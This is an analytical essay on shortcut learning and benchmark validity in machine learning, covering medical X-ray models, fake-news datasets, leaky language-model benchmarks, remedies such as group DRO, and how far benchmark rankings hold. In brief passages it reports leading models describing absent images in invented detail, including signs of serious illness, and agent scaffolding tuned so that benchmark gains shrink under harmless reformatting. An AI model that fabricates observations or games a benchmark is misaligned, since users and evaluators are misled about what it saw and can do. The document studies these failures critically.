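Models can easily pass external tests by using some shortcuts, even though these tests are the most trusted of the five. For example, doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube, do well in every hospital and then miss untreated patients. A targeted test using X-rays of collapsed lungs without tubes would catch this, but its designers would first have to recognize that the tube could be a shortcut.

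Automatic detectors have a similar limit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one cue in COVID-19 datasets. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, which computer scientists compiled, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. This rules out those two cues in the three collections, but not others, such as differences in the letters.

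*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors that look for traits such as sex or age in the numbers a network computes from an image. On artificial data with no shortcut, three detectors raised an alarm every time. Four others never raised one, however strong the shortcut was. Requiring alarms from at least seven detectors removed the false alarms. But even a correct alarm shows only that the network's numbers contain the trait, and a network can encode a patient's sex without using it for the diagnosis.

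### Correcting the error

Finding the word-overlap shortcut also suggested a way to fix it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to the MultiNLI training data, making it about 8% larger. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The repair was incomplete. When the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the extra training data, BERT sometimes failed on those. In one case it seems to have replaced one shortcut with another, treating every passive premise as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow. McCoy and colleagues could detect this failure too, because English grammar determines the right answer.

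Medical labels are less certain than grammatical ones. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues' software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, which may partly explain the high pneumonia rate there. An X-ray also can't establish pneumonia without the patient's symptoms. Hospitals can reduce these problems by having doctors review the full records. For COVID-19, DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing the X-rays in the same way as those the model will be used on, and having it rate how much evidence of disease is visible.

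Some of the same tests would work on software that supposedly detects honesty from portraits. Researchers could swap the lighting of two portraits, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters. If the software changed its answers, they would know it was faulty without having to define honesty, because lighting doesn't affect how honest a person is. But they could not retrain the software as McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT, because without an agreed definition of honesty they would have no right answers to train it on.

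## Do cleaner data and larger models remove shortcuts?

People can agree more easily on what makes a news report true than on what makes a person honest. A report that the Senate passed a bill is true if the Senate passed it, and anyone can look up the vote. Fake-news detection therefore has a sound target, but the text of an article rarely shows whether its claims are true. Models given only the text still score above 98% on ISOT, a popular fake-news dataset. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines what these models had learned.

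### One news agency against the rest

ISOT contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. No publisher appears in both groups, so a model can do well just by learning what a Reuters article looks like.

Every article also has a subject field, and the two groups share no subjects. Articles under "worldnews" are always real, for example, and those under "left-news" are always fake. Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, without any text, and it got every test article right. Its F1 was therefore 1.000. F1 combines precision (P, the share of flagged articles that are fake) with recall (R, the share of fake articles that the model flags):

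F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If there are 120 fake articles and a model flags 100 articles, 90 of them fake, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82.

After deleting the subject field, Verma cleaned the text. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training data. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates only lowered a simple linear model's F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

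The remaining cues are spread throughout the writing. Reuters articles use "said" and name the day of the week, while the fake articles mention videos and credit Getty Images. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most predictive words, F1 was still 0.926. Cleaning works on cues that someone can list, and this corpus has too many small cues to list.

Recognising the publisher can be useful because Reuters is more reliable than the flagged websites, so its style is evidence that a story is true. But a reader can usually identify the publisher from the web address, and a detector that relies on style will fail when Reuters gets a story wrong or a fake site imitates its style.

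### New topics and a new dataset

Verma then tested the models on unfamiliar subjects. The real articles were about politics in the training data and world news in the test data, and the fake articles also came from different subject categories.

One of Verma's measures was average precision, which scores how well a model ranks articles from most to least suspicious. For each fake article, one calculates the share of articles up to and including it that are fake, and averages these shares. If the fakes rank first, second and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 ≈ 0.92.

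The average precision of Verma's best linear model fell from 0.9995 on the ordinary test to 0.9475 on the new subjects. Verma treats the whole drop as a loss of ability, but the share of fakes also fell, from 46% to 12%, and average precision tends to fall when fakes become rarer. Another of Verma's tests shows that the rarity of fakes explains little of the drop. A model trained on older articles still scored 0.9964 on newer ones, only 11% of which were fake. Testing on later articles therefore doesn't expose the shortcut, probably because publishers keep their style from one year to the next.

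Verma repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large amount of general text. The false-alarm rates in this table follow from the recall and accuracy that Verma reports.

| | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, ordinary test | 0.9905 | 0.9993 |
| Average precision, ordinary test | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Average precision, new subjects | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |
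| Real articles flagged as fake, ordinary test | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Real articles flagged as fake, new subjects | 5.5% | 77% |

DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the original mix of articles but much worse on the new one. A different cut-off would have prevented many of the false alarms, but choosing one requires labelled articles on the new subjects. Testing on held-out articles about the old subjects did not reveal the problem, since DistilBERT's F1 there was 0.9995. Verma trained DistilBERT five times, and its average precision on the new subjects was below the linear model's every time.

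Verma concludes that the stronger model exploited the shortcut more efficiently. That is plausible, but DistilBERT saw punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed for the linear models. Verma argues that this could only have helped DistilBERT, but punctuation is part of a publisher's style and could have made the shortcut easier to learn. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026), four formatting features (line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotes and em dashes) were enough to distinguish human-written from machine-written text with an AUC of 0.943 to 0.997 on three sets of documents.

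Verma took models trained on ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, and all were less accurate than a rule that labels every statement true. The statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure. But a model that had learned to recognise false claims should still have performed better.

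### Are long articles fake?

Length can be a cue. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, studied Ax-to-Grind, an Urdu news collection in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. A language model trained on it had an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles. Haroon then ran the model on Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, where real and fake articles both average about 160 to 170 words. The model labeled 99.7% of them fake, although only half were. Training on Notri-Fact and testing on Ax-to-Grind worked much better, with an F1 of 0.771.

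Haroon reports the failure as a "macro F1" of 0.005, which can't be right. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes, and a model that labels nearly everything fake in a balanced set gets about 0.34. The 0.005 fits the F1 score for real articles alone. The failure is still almost complete, because the model no longer distinguishes real articles from fake ones.

Haroon blames article length, and the pattern is consistent with this, since every Notri-Fact article is long compared with the 35-word reports in the model's training data. The other evidence is weaker. When Haroon cut all the Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words and retrained the model, its F1 on that collection barely changed (0.922). The model therefore didn't need the full difference in length, but a cut at 50 words still leaves many real articles shorter than fake ones. A more direct test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact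 articles and see whether the original model still classifies them as fake.

The sarcasm results don't fit the explanation well either. Haroon used a set of tweets in which ironic and ordinary posts are equally long, and a set of forum posts in which sarcastic ones average 42 words and the others 56. If length were the main problem, a model trained on the tweets should transfer better than one trained on the forum posts. The model trained on the forum posts transferred fairly well, with an F1 of 0.642 on the tweets. For the opposite direction, Haroon says in one place that performance collapsed and in another that a technical error prevented the experiment, so that result is unusable.

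### The case for scale

All these models are small by current standards, and there are good reasons to expect larger ones to do better. A model trained on much of the internet has seen many examples in which a cue appears without the answer it usually accompanies. Researchers also usually test large models without first training them on the benchmark, so the models have less opportunity to learn its quirks.

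Some evidence supports the idea that cleaner data and larger models remove shortcuts. The current models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested did well even when the familiar cues were missing. Broader training helps even without a larger model. *UNMASK* compares BERT with RoBERTa, which has a similar design but learned from far more text. After the same training on MultiNLI, BERT got about 52% right on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, and RoBERTa got 74%. RoBERTa also did not rely on three cues for contradiction that BERT used.

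But RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT at detecting toxic online comments. Models often learn to treat the mention of a group, such as a religion, as a sign of toxicity. *UNMASK* measures this by dividing the comments into subsets by label and by the group they mention. On the subset where each model did worst, BERT classified 59% of comments correctly and RoBERTa 56%.

Making a model larger can also reduce one kind of distraction and worsen another. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest were four times as good as the smallest at resisting false claims in a prompt, but twice as likely to copy irrelevant words from it.

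*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) extends the comparison to much larger models by examining three versions of Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, that were trained on the same example answers. Those answers contained accidental patterns. For instance, requests with the phrase "Write a Python function" tended to get code without any introduction. The smallest model followed such patterns most consistently, but all three had learned them, so increasing model size did little to remove them.

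### Answers that give themselves away

Benchmarks for large models contain cues too. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in 19 benchmarks, and on measures such as readability. On nine of the benchmarks, the classifiers predicted the answers noticeably better than chance. On two, which covered corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning, they scored more than 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Models from four developers, including OpenAI and Meta, tended to do better on the questions that the classifiers also got right. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this inconclusive, because those questions may be easier.

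TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the current version, a model chooses between a true and a false answer to each question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ignored the questions and measured six features of the answers, such as their length and how many negative words they contain. These features distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the best cue, and it is partly legitimate, since the right response to a misconception is often "No". HaluEval QA, which tests whether models notice invented answers, had a much cruder flaw. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the six features gave an AUC of 0.973.

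A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question isn't always relying on a shallow shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options and found that some of their strategies were shallow while others were less problematic. Longer reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of 36 comparisons when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. It therefore seems to help mainly with the intended task.

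### Answering without the picture

Many benchmarks ask questions about images, so a model without the image should do badly. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six such benchmarks and tested four leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. They often described the missing images in detail, and sometimes the descriptions included signs of a serious illness.

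The 70% to 80% figure overstates the problem because Asadi and colleagues don't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. On questions with two options, a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses without it keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. General knowledge explains some of the rest. According to *MMGist* (2026), models answered 51.2% of the questions in MMMU, a university-level test, without the images, partly because some questions require only factual knowledge.

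Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a benchmark's questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the answers must therefore be predictable from the text of the questions. This doesn't show that the leading models used the same cues, because the small model was trained on the benchmark to find them.

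Other benchmarks are harder to answer without images. When images were removed, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45% to 20% on the Korean test in *KMMMU* (2026), and six open models lost 34 to 61 percentage points on the basic version of each question in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). A model's reliance on images can also vary widely between tasks in the same benchmark. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task in which the layout never changed, while models lost up to 60 points on tasks that required looking at the image. So question design matters at least as much as model size.

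Testing a model without the image can miss some leaks. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they let it assume there was one. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends a stricter check, in which designers train a model on the text of most test questions and see whether it can answer the rest. This can reveal patterns that a model would learn only from many questions from the same source.

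### Filtering out the easy examples

One remedy is to delete the examples that a model can answer using shortcuts. In adversarial filtering, as Namjoo and colleagues describe it, researchers use an existing language model to convert each example into numbers. They train many simple classifiers on those numbers, discard the examples that the classifiers predict most easily, and repeat.

Namjoo and colleagues use a more transparent version for TruthfulQA. They fit a classifier to their six features and give each pair of answers a score:

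b = Σ |β| × |Δ|

Here β is the classifier's weight for a feature, and Δ is the difference between the true and false answers on that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair follows the general trend. For example, the true answer may have more negative words than the false one. They remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier, and repeat until it does little better than chance. Then they put back any pairs that don't raise its accuracy well above chance again.

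This lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.715 to 0.528, but it removed 40% of the questions, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs. It also guarantees only that those six features no longer help. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a language model given only the answer options scored 83% on the original pairs. Some of that score probably comes from knowledge of which statements are true, but some may come from cues that the six features miss.

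Filtering also works only if the dataset contains examples that don't follow the shortcut. In some TruthfulQA pairs, the true answer has fewer negative words than the false one, so removing other pairs can balance the data. ISOT has no fake articles from Reuters, so removing articles can't balance it.

### Adding examples that break the cue

Researchers can also create examples that the dataset lacks. They might edit a photo to move a cow from a field to a beach and keep the label, or change one word in a sentence so that the right answer changes. These counterfactual examples discourage a model from relying on a shortcut, because following it now produces errors during training.

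McCoy and colleagues' partly successful repair of BERT was of this kind. Results for newer models are also mixed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on 124 misleading cues in images. Training on artificial examples helped the models handle cues that were not in their training examples, which is better than patching known faults, but it lowered their overall performance.

The same idea works for the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, which developers often tune to raise a benchmark score. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested software that had gained 8.57 percentage points on a set of programming tasks. The gain shrank to 3.81 points when they changed the tasks' formatting and the order of some fields, without changing the problems. They then tuned another version while a second program kept looking for harmless changes that would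 reduce its gain. This version gained 11.43 points and kept 10.48 after the same change. The test had only 21 tasks. If each was attempted five times, which would fit the percentages, the first version's gain fell from nine extra successes to four, and the second's from twelve to eleven.

The usefulness of counterfactual examples depends on how accurate their labels are. *UNMASK* uses one language model to edit sentences and another to check that the right answer hasn't changed. In an audit of 100 edits that had passed this check, 94 had kept the right answer. A few wrong labels do little harm in grammar exercises, where a person can spot them, but a doctor would need to confirm what an edited medical scan shows.

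### Training for the worst-off group

A third approach keeps the data and changes what training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can ignore a small group of examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average error in group g)

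The earlier example of cows and camels has four groups, with each animal shown on grass and on sand. A model that classifies by background gets 95% right on average but 0% of the cows on sand. A model that classifies by the animal's outline gets 80% right in every group, so group DRO would favor it.

Deep feature reweighting, a related method that takes less compute, retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work because networks often learn the harder feature without using it. In *UNMASK*, the method raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group of online comments from 59% to 72%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 56% to 72%.

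However, the method did not help with sentence inference. BERT's best result on that task came from training it alongside a small model given only the suspected cues, so that BERT benefits less from using them. This raised BERT's score on HANS from 52% to 65%. On the comments, a method of this kind raised the worst group's score to only 65% or 66%.

### The benchmarks for remedies disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found the same inconsistency on a larger scale when they compared 22 methods across eight benchmarks that researchers use to test remedies. In earlier published results, deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds, where models must identify birds against misleading backgrounds, but the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset.

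One reason is that the benchmarks don't all pose the same problem. Bell and colleagues trained one model normally and another with more weight on small groups, then compared how well each predicted the labels of the worst group. The extra weight improved predictions on Waterbirds but worsened them on NICO++. A misleading cue is probably not the main difficulty in NICO++, so a method that removes such cues would help little.

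They suggest that a useful benchmark should meet three conditions: normal training does badly on some group, different methods get different scores, and benchmarks with similar difficulties rank the methods alike. ImageNetBG, a popular test with altered backgrounds, met none of them.

They advise developers to find the benchmark most like their own data and use the method that did best on it. This beat the usual practice of averaging over all benchmarks on most of the datasets they tried, but sometimes by very little. On photographs of household objects from around the world, for example, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.65% to 59.25%. Simple methods, such as showing the model examples from small groups more often, did consistently well, so they are a sensible place to start.

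### When no amount of such data would help

All these remedies need examples in which the cue predicts the wrong answer, or someone who can create them. Group DRO can give more weight to a small group but not to an empty one. In ISOT, the groups "fake article from Reuters" and "real article from a flagged website" are both empty, so, as Verma points out, a model that recognises publishers can fit the data at least as well as one that judges truth.

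Researchers could fill those groups by collecting articles from many publishers, having fact-checkers rate each one, and including true and false stories from the same outlet. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) shows that rebuilding a dataset can remove a shortcut. In two older collections for testing whether models notice unanswerable questions, those questions could be identified almost perfectly from the wording alone. In the rebuilt dataset, a classifier given only the wording did no better than chance.

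In fake news detection, cleaner data would expose a second problem, which is that the text may not contain the evidence needed to judge whether it is true. Suppose researchers take Reuters reports of parliamentary votes and change the numbers in half of them, so that "The bill passed by 52 votes to 48" becomes "The bill passed by 54 votes to 46". The style is identical and the labels are certain, but nothing in the sentence shows which version is true. A model that had memorized a fifth of the votes during training could get those right and guess the rest, for an accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Its accuracy would be 50% on votes that took place after its training, regardless of its size or how many such sentences it had been trained on.

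Fake news in practice is often easier to spot than this, because its claims may be absurd or its sources vague. But to judge a plausible claim about a recent event, a model needs information beyond the article. FEVER, a dataset that Verma contrasts with ISOT, pairs each claim with evidence from Wikipedia, so a model can compare the two. Namjoo and colleagues note that negative words in FEVER's claims also help predict the labels. But because the input includes evidence, a model could still do the task if those cues were removed.

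## Does a benchmark need a defined construct if it ranks models well?

A model that recognises Reuters articles is a poor judge of truth, but that may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know which of two network designs learns better. A benchmark can rank the designs without a defined construct, just as a race can find the fastest runner without a definition of athletic ability. The benchmark may be flawed, but both designs face the same flaws, as runners do when a course is slightly short.

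In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks mainly for how they rank models. He argues that the ranking tends to hold on other data even when the scores change. Hardt accepts most complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers build models that exploit quirks in the data. Statisticians advise locking test data away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online and reuse them for years. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove progress anyway. The best example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that was central to image recognition in the 2010s.

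### Nearly the same order on new photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested existing models on a second test set that they built to match the first. They took 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the originals, and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions. Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order barely changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, came 64th on both sets. The model in first place fell to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them. A straight line fits the results well:

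new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

One might suspect that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test pictures. To check, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_S is a model's error on the old test set, L_D is its expected error under the old collection process, and the primed terms are the same for the new set. The first part is the effect of tuning, the second is the difference between the two collections, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 pictures, sampling error explains only about one point. Tuning should have inflated the newest models' scores on the old set most, so their lead should have shrunk on the new pictures. Instead it grew slightly, since each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

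Recht and colleagues conclude that their pictures were a little harder than the originals. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet by searching the captions of web images. Models trained on the original did much worse on the recreation, where pictures of the same class look less alike. A benchmark whose scores move by ten points because of such choices is a bad measuring instrument, but the choices do little harm to its use for ranking models.

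For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They chose 1,000 classes that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats" and "batter", and used software to pick pictures whose captions resembled the classes' dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, fixing the amount of tuning so that they couldn't steer the results towards the ranking they expected. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, out of 362,880 possible orders. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so on both datasets the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet, the worst.

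A short calculation shows why bad labels need not disturb a ranking. Suppose that a share *e* of the test labels are random. With 1,000 classes, a model will hardly ever match a random label, so a model that would otherwise score *a* scores about

(1 − e) × a

If 30% of the labels are random, scores of 57% and 85% fall to about 40% and 60%, as on ImageNot, and the order stays the same. The ImageNot scores were also lower for other reasons, such as more varied pictures. But the order is preserved only if the errors are random. Strangers who rate portraits for honesty probably don't err at random, so using their ratings as labels could put the wrong model first.

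### Where rankings change

Salaudeen and Hardt retrained each architecture on the new data, so their result applies to architectures rather than to trained models. A trained model can rank highly because it learned a shortcut. Among the pneumonia networks trained on different mixes of patients, the one that scored best at its own hospitals did worst in Indiana. A ranking is therefore more reliable for an engineer choosing an architecture than for a hospital choosing a finished product.

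Rankings are also less reliable when the models perform similarly or the new data are unusual. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 randomly generated designs and found that a good result on ImageNet did not guarantee one on other datasets, such as pictures of insects. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), gains on the original labels at first closely matched gains on corrected labels, but they matched less closely as models improved.

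Hardt acknowledges that language models pose a bigger problem. Developers train them on much of the internet, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. To correct for this, Hardt proposes training all the models on the same task-specific examples before comparing them. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, so the order of two models can depend on which others are included.

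For example, suppose that model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and that the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now add a weak model, C, that comes last on the three tasks A won but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out a different problem with averaging scores instead of places, which is that one bad result can give a low rank to a model that does well on the other tasks.

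The pragmatic case is therefore strong for benchmarks that compare network designs on a single task, but much weaker for those that developers now use to compare language models.

### What people read into the results

Most people treat a benchmark result as more than the outcome of a contest. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset could support such a claim. Their title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has oddly specific rooms, including one for carrots.

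They find the same arbitrariness in real benchmarks. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, began with 30 task proposals from an informal survey of its creators' colleagues. Its creators filtered these largely on practical grounds, such as licensing problems, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. ImageNet's classes come from a database of English words. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India.

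A dataset can be representative without containing everything. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions of people if the pollsters draw them at random from a full list. But nobody has a full list of the things people do with language, so GLUE is not a random sample from one, and a larger GLUE would have the same problem. Raji and colleagues similarly say that expanding benchmarks isn't the solution. They want researchers to use benchmarks for concrete tasks in a known setting, and to study broader abilities in other ways, such as by analysing a model's errors.

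Raji and colleagues disagree with Hardt only narrowly. They accept that benchmarks are useful, and Hardt accepts that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn readers not to extend their findings about rankings to benchmarks meant to measure what a model is capable of.

### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what someone has to assume to draw a larger conclusion from a score. They write it as

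M(F) ∧ A → I

Measurements of a set of models imply a conclusion only together with some assumptions. The reasoning from measurements to conclusion can be described in five steps, and more ambitious claims usually need more of them.

| Step | Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, come at random from one source, and are numerous enough |
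| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up on related problems and data, and one way of scoring is informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | It would do as well at the task itself | The learning problem captures the task, the data represent its classes, and the score reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are varied enough, the data are plentiful, and the input includes everything relevant |
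| Decision | People should act on the result | The decision rule serves its purpose, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects |

On ImageNet, the first step is fairly safe, apart from possible problems with reused test pictures. Extrapolation fails for scores but mostly works for rankings. Conceptualisation works only in part. About a fifth of the pictures have more than one plausible label, so the ImageNet competition accepted an answer if the official label was among the model's five guesses. A model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" is therefore marked correct on a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

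Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can track engineering progress if people use it only to rank models. But this justifies only the extrapolation step. If a benchmark's target is undefined, a stable ranking would show that the models differ consistently, but not what they differ in. For example, if two groups of strangers rated the same portraits for honesty, scoring models against either group's ratings would probably produce similar rankings, even though the top model might be unable to tell who is honest.

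In the predictability step, a low score does not prove that a trait is undetectable, just as a high score does not prove that a model has detected it. In 2017, researchers entered 160 models in the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds from surveys of 4,242 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Freiesleben and Zezulka think it goes too far to conclude from this that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, which makes it hard to learn which ones matter. Later interviews also found influences that the surveys had missed. For example, one girl did better at school than the models predicted because she had strong support from people outside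 her immediate family.

The competition also shows that a ranking can be fragile. When researchers repeatedly redrew the test set from the same data, the model that best predicted school grades changed more than half the time. All the models did badly, so chance could easily determine which one came first. If critics are right that faces reveal very little about character, a benchmark for judging character from faces would probably have the same problem if models had no shortcuts to use.

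### Olympiad problems and reasoning

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with a claim and ask what evidence it needs. The claim can be about something people can observe directly (a criterion), such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone might claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They consider the first claim reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve techniques such as linear algebra, but this is a weak reason, since contestants are supposed to need only school mathematics. A better reason to prefer the first claim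 is that anyone can test it directly by giving the system the textbook questions.

No single check would settle the second claim. Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that bear on it:

- **Content:** whether the problems cover everything relevant to reasoning.
- **Criterion:** whether the scores predict results on an accepted test.
- **Construct:** whether the scores reflect all parts of reasoning and nothing else.
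- **External:** whether the skill carries over to other settings.
- **Consequential:** what happens when people rely on the scores.

They object that human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, for which Olympiad results provide little evidence. But their original claim was about mathematical reasoning, where common sense matters less. Although the paper is about making careful claims, it broadens the construct from mathematical reasoning to human reasoning in general within two sentences.

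Their most useful point is that a benchmark can fail to measure reasoning and still support a narrower claim, such as that a model can solve Olympiad problems. That ability is impressive whether or not we call it reasoning.

Researchers can also test a construct by comparing benchmarks, much as Cronbach and Meehl compared their anxiety test with other measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to mathematical reasoning, for which there are many benchmarks. If they measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. The simplest version assumes that

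score of model i on benchmark j = λⱼ × (ability of model i) + error

where λⱼ is how strongly benchmark j depends on the ability. The scores should also be less closely related to scores for different abilities. Suppose that two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across a hundred models, but that each also correlates at 0.9 with a spelling test. Something general, such as the amount of training data, could then explain all three results, and the agreement between the mathematics benchmarks would say little about mathematics.

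### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many benchmark papers offer no such evidence. For their review, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then used a language model to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

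The experts then answered questions about each paper, such as whether it defined what it was testing. For 46 of the papers, two reviewers answered them independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are rough.

Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. The review's figures imply that only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely agreed definition. The figure of 53.4% for papers that gave evidence of validity may be generous, since it includes those whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available.

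Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, which matters even to people who care only about rankings. On a random test of 500 questions, a model with a long-run accuracy of 80% has about a one in five chance of outscoring a model with a long-run accuracy of 82%, if their errors are unrelated.

Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, in detail. Its creators describe it as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models did noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school math, but want more clarity when people use the results to make claims about logical reasoning.

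### Is "reasoning" as bad a target as criminality?

Singling out researchers who predict criminality from faces may seem unfair if many other benchmarks also lack an agreed target. Comparing GSM8K with Wu and Zhang's photographs is useful here.

| | Reasoning, from GSM8K | Criminality, from faces |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An ability of the model, with no agreed definition | A disposition of the person in the photograph, with no agreed definition |
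| Label | The answer to the problem, which anyone can check | Whether the picture came from the police or from the internet |
| Input | Everything needed to work out the answer | A face, which may contain nothing relevant |

Reasoning and criminality are about equally vague, but the two datasets' labels relate to them differently. GSM8K's labels are answers to math problems, and nobody claims that they record reasoning. People infer reasoning from a model's correct answers. If that inference is wrong, the answers are still correct and the model is still useful. Wu and Zhang's labels are supposed to record criminality itself, so if they don't, a model that predicts them has not achieved anything useful.

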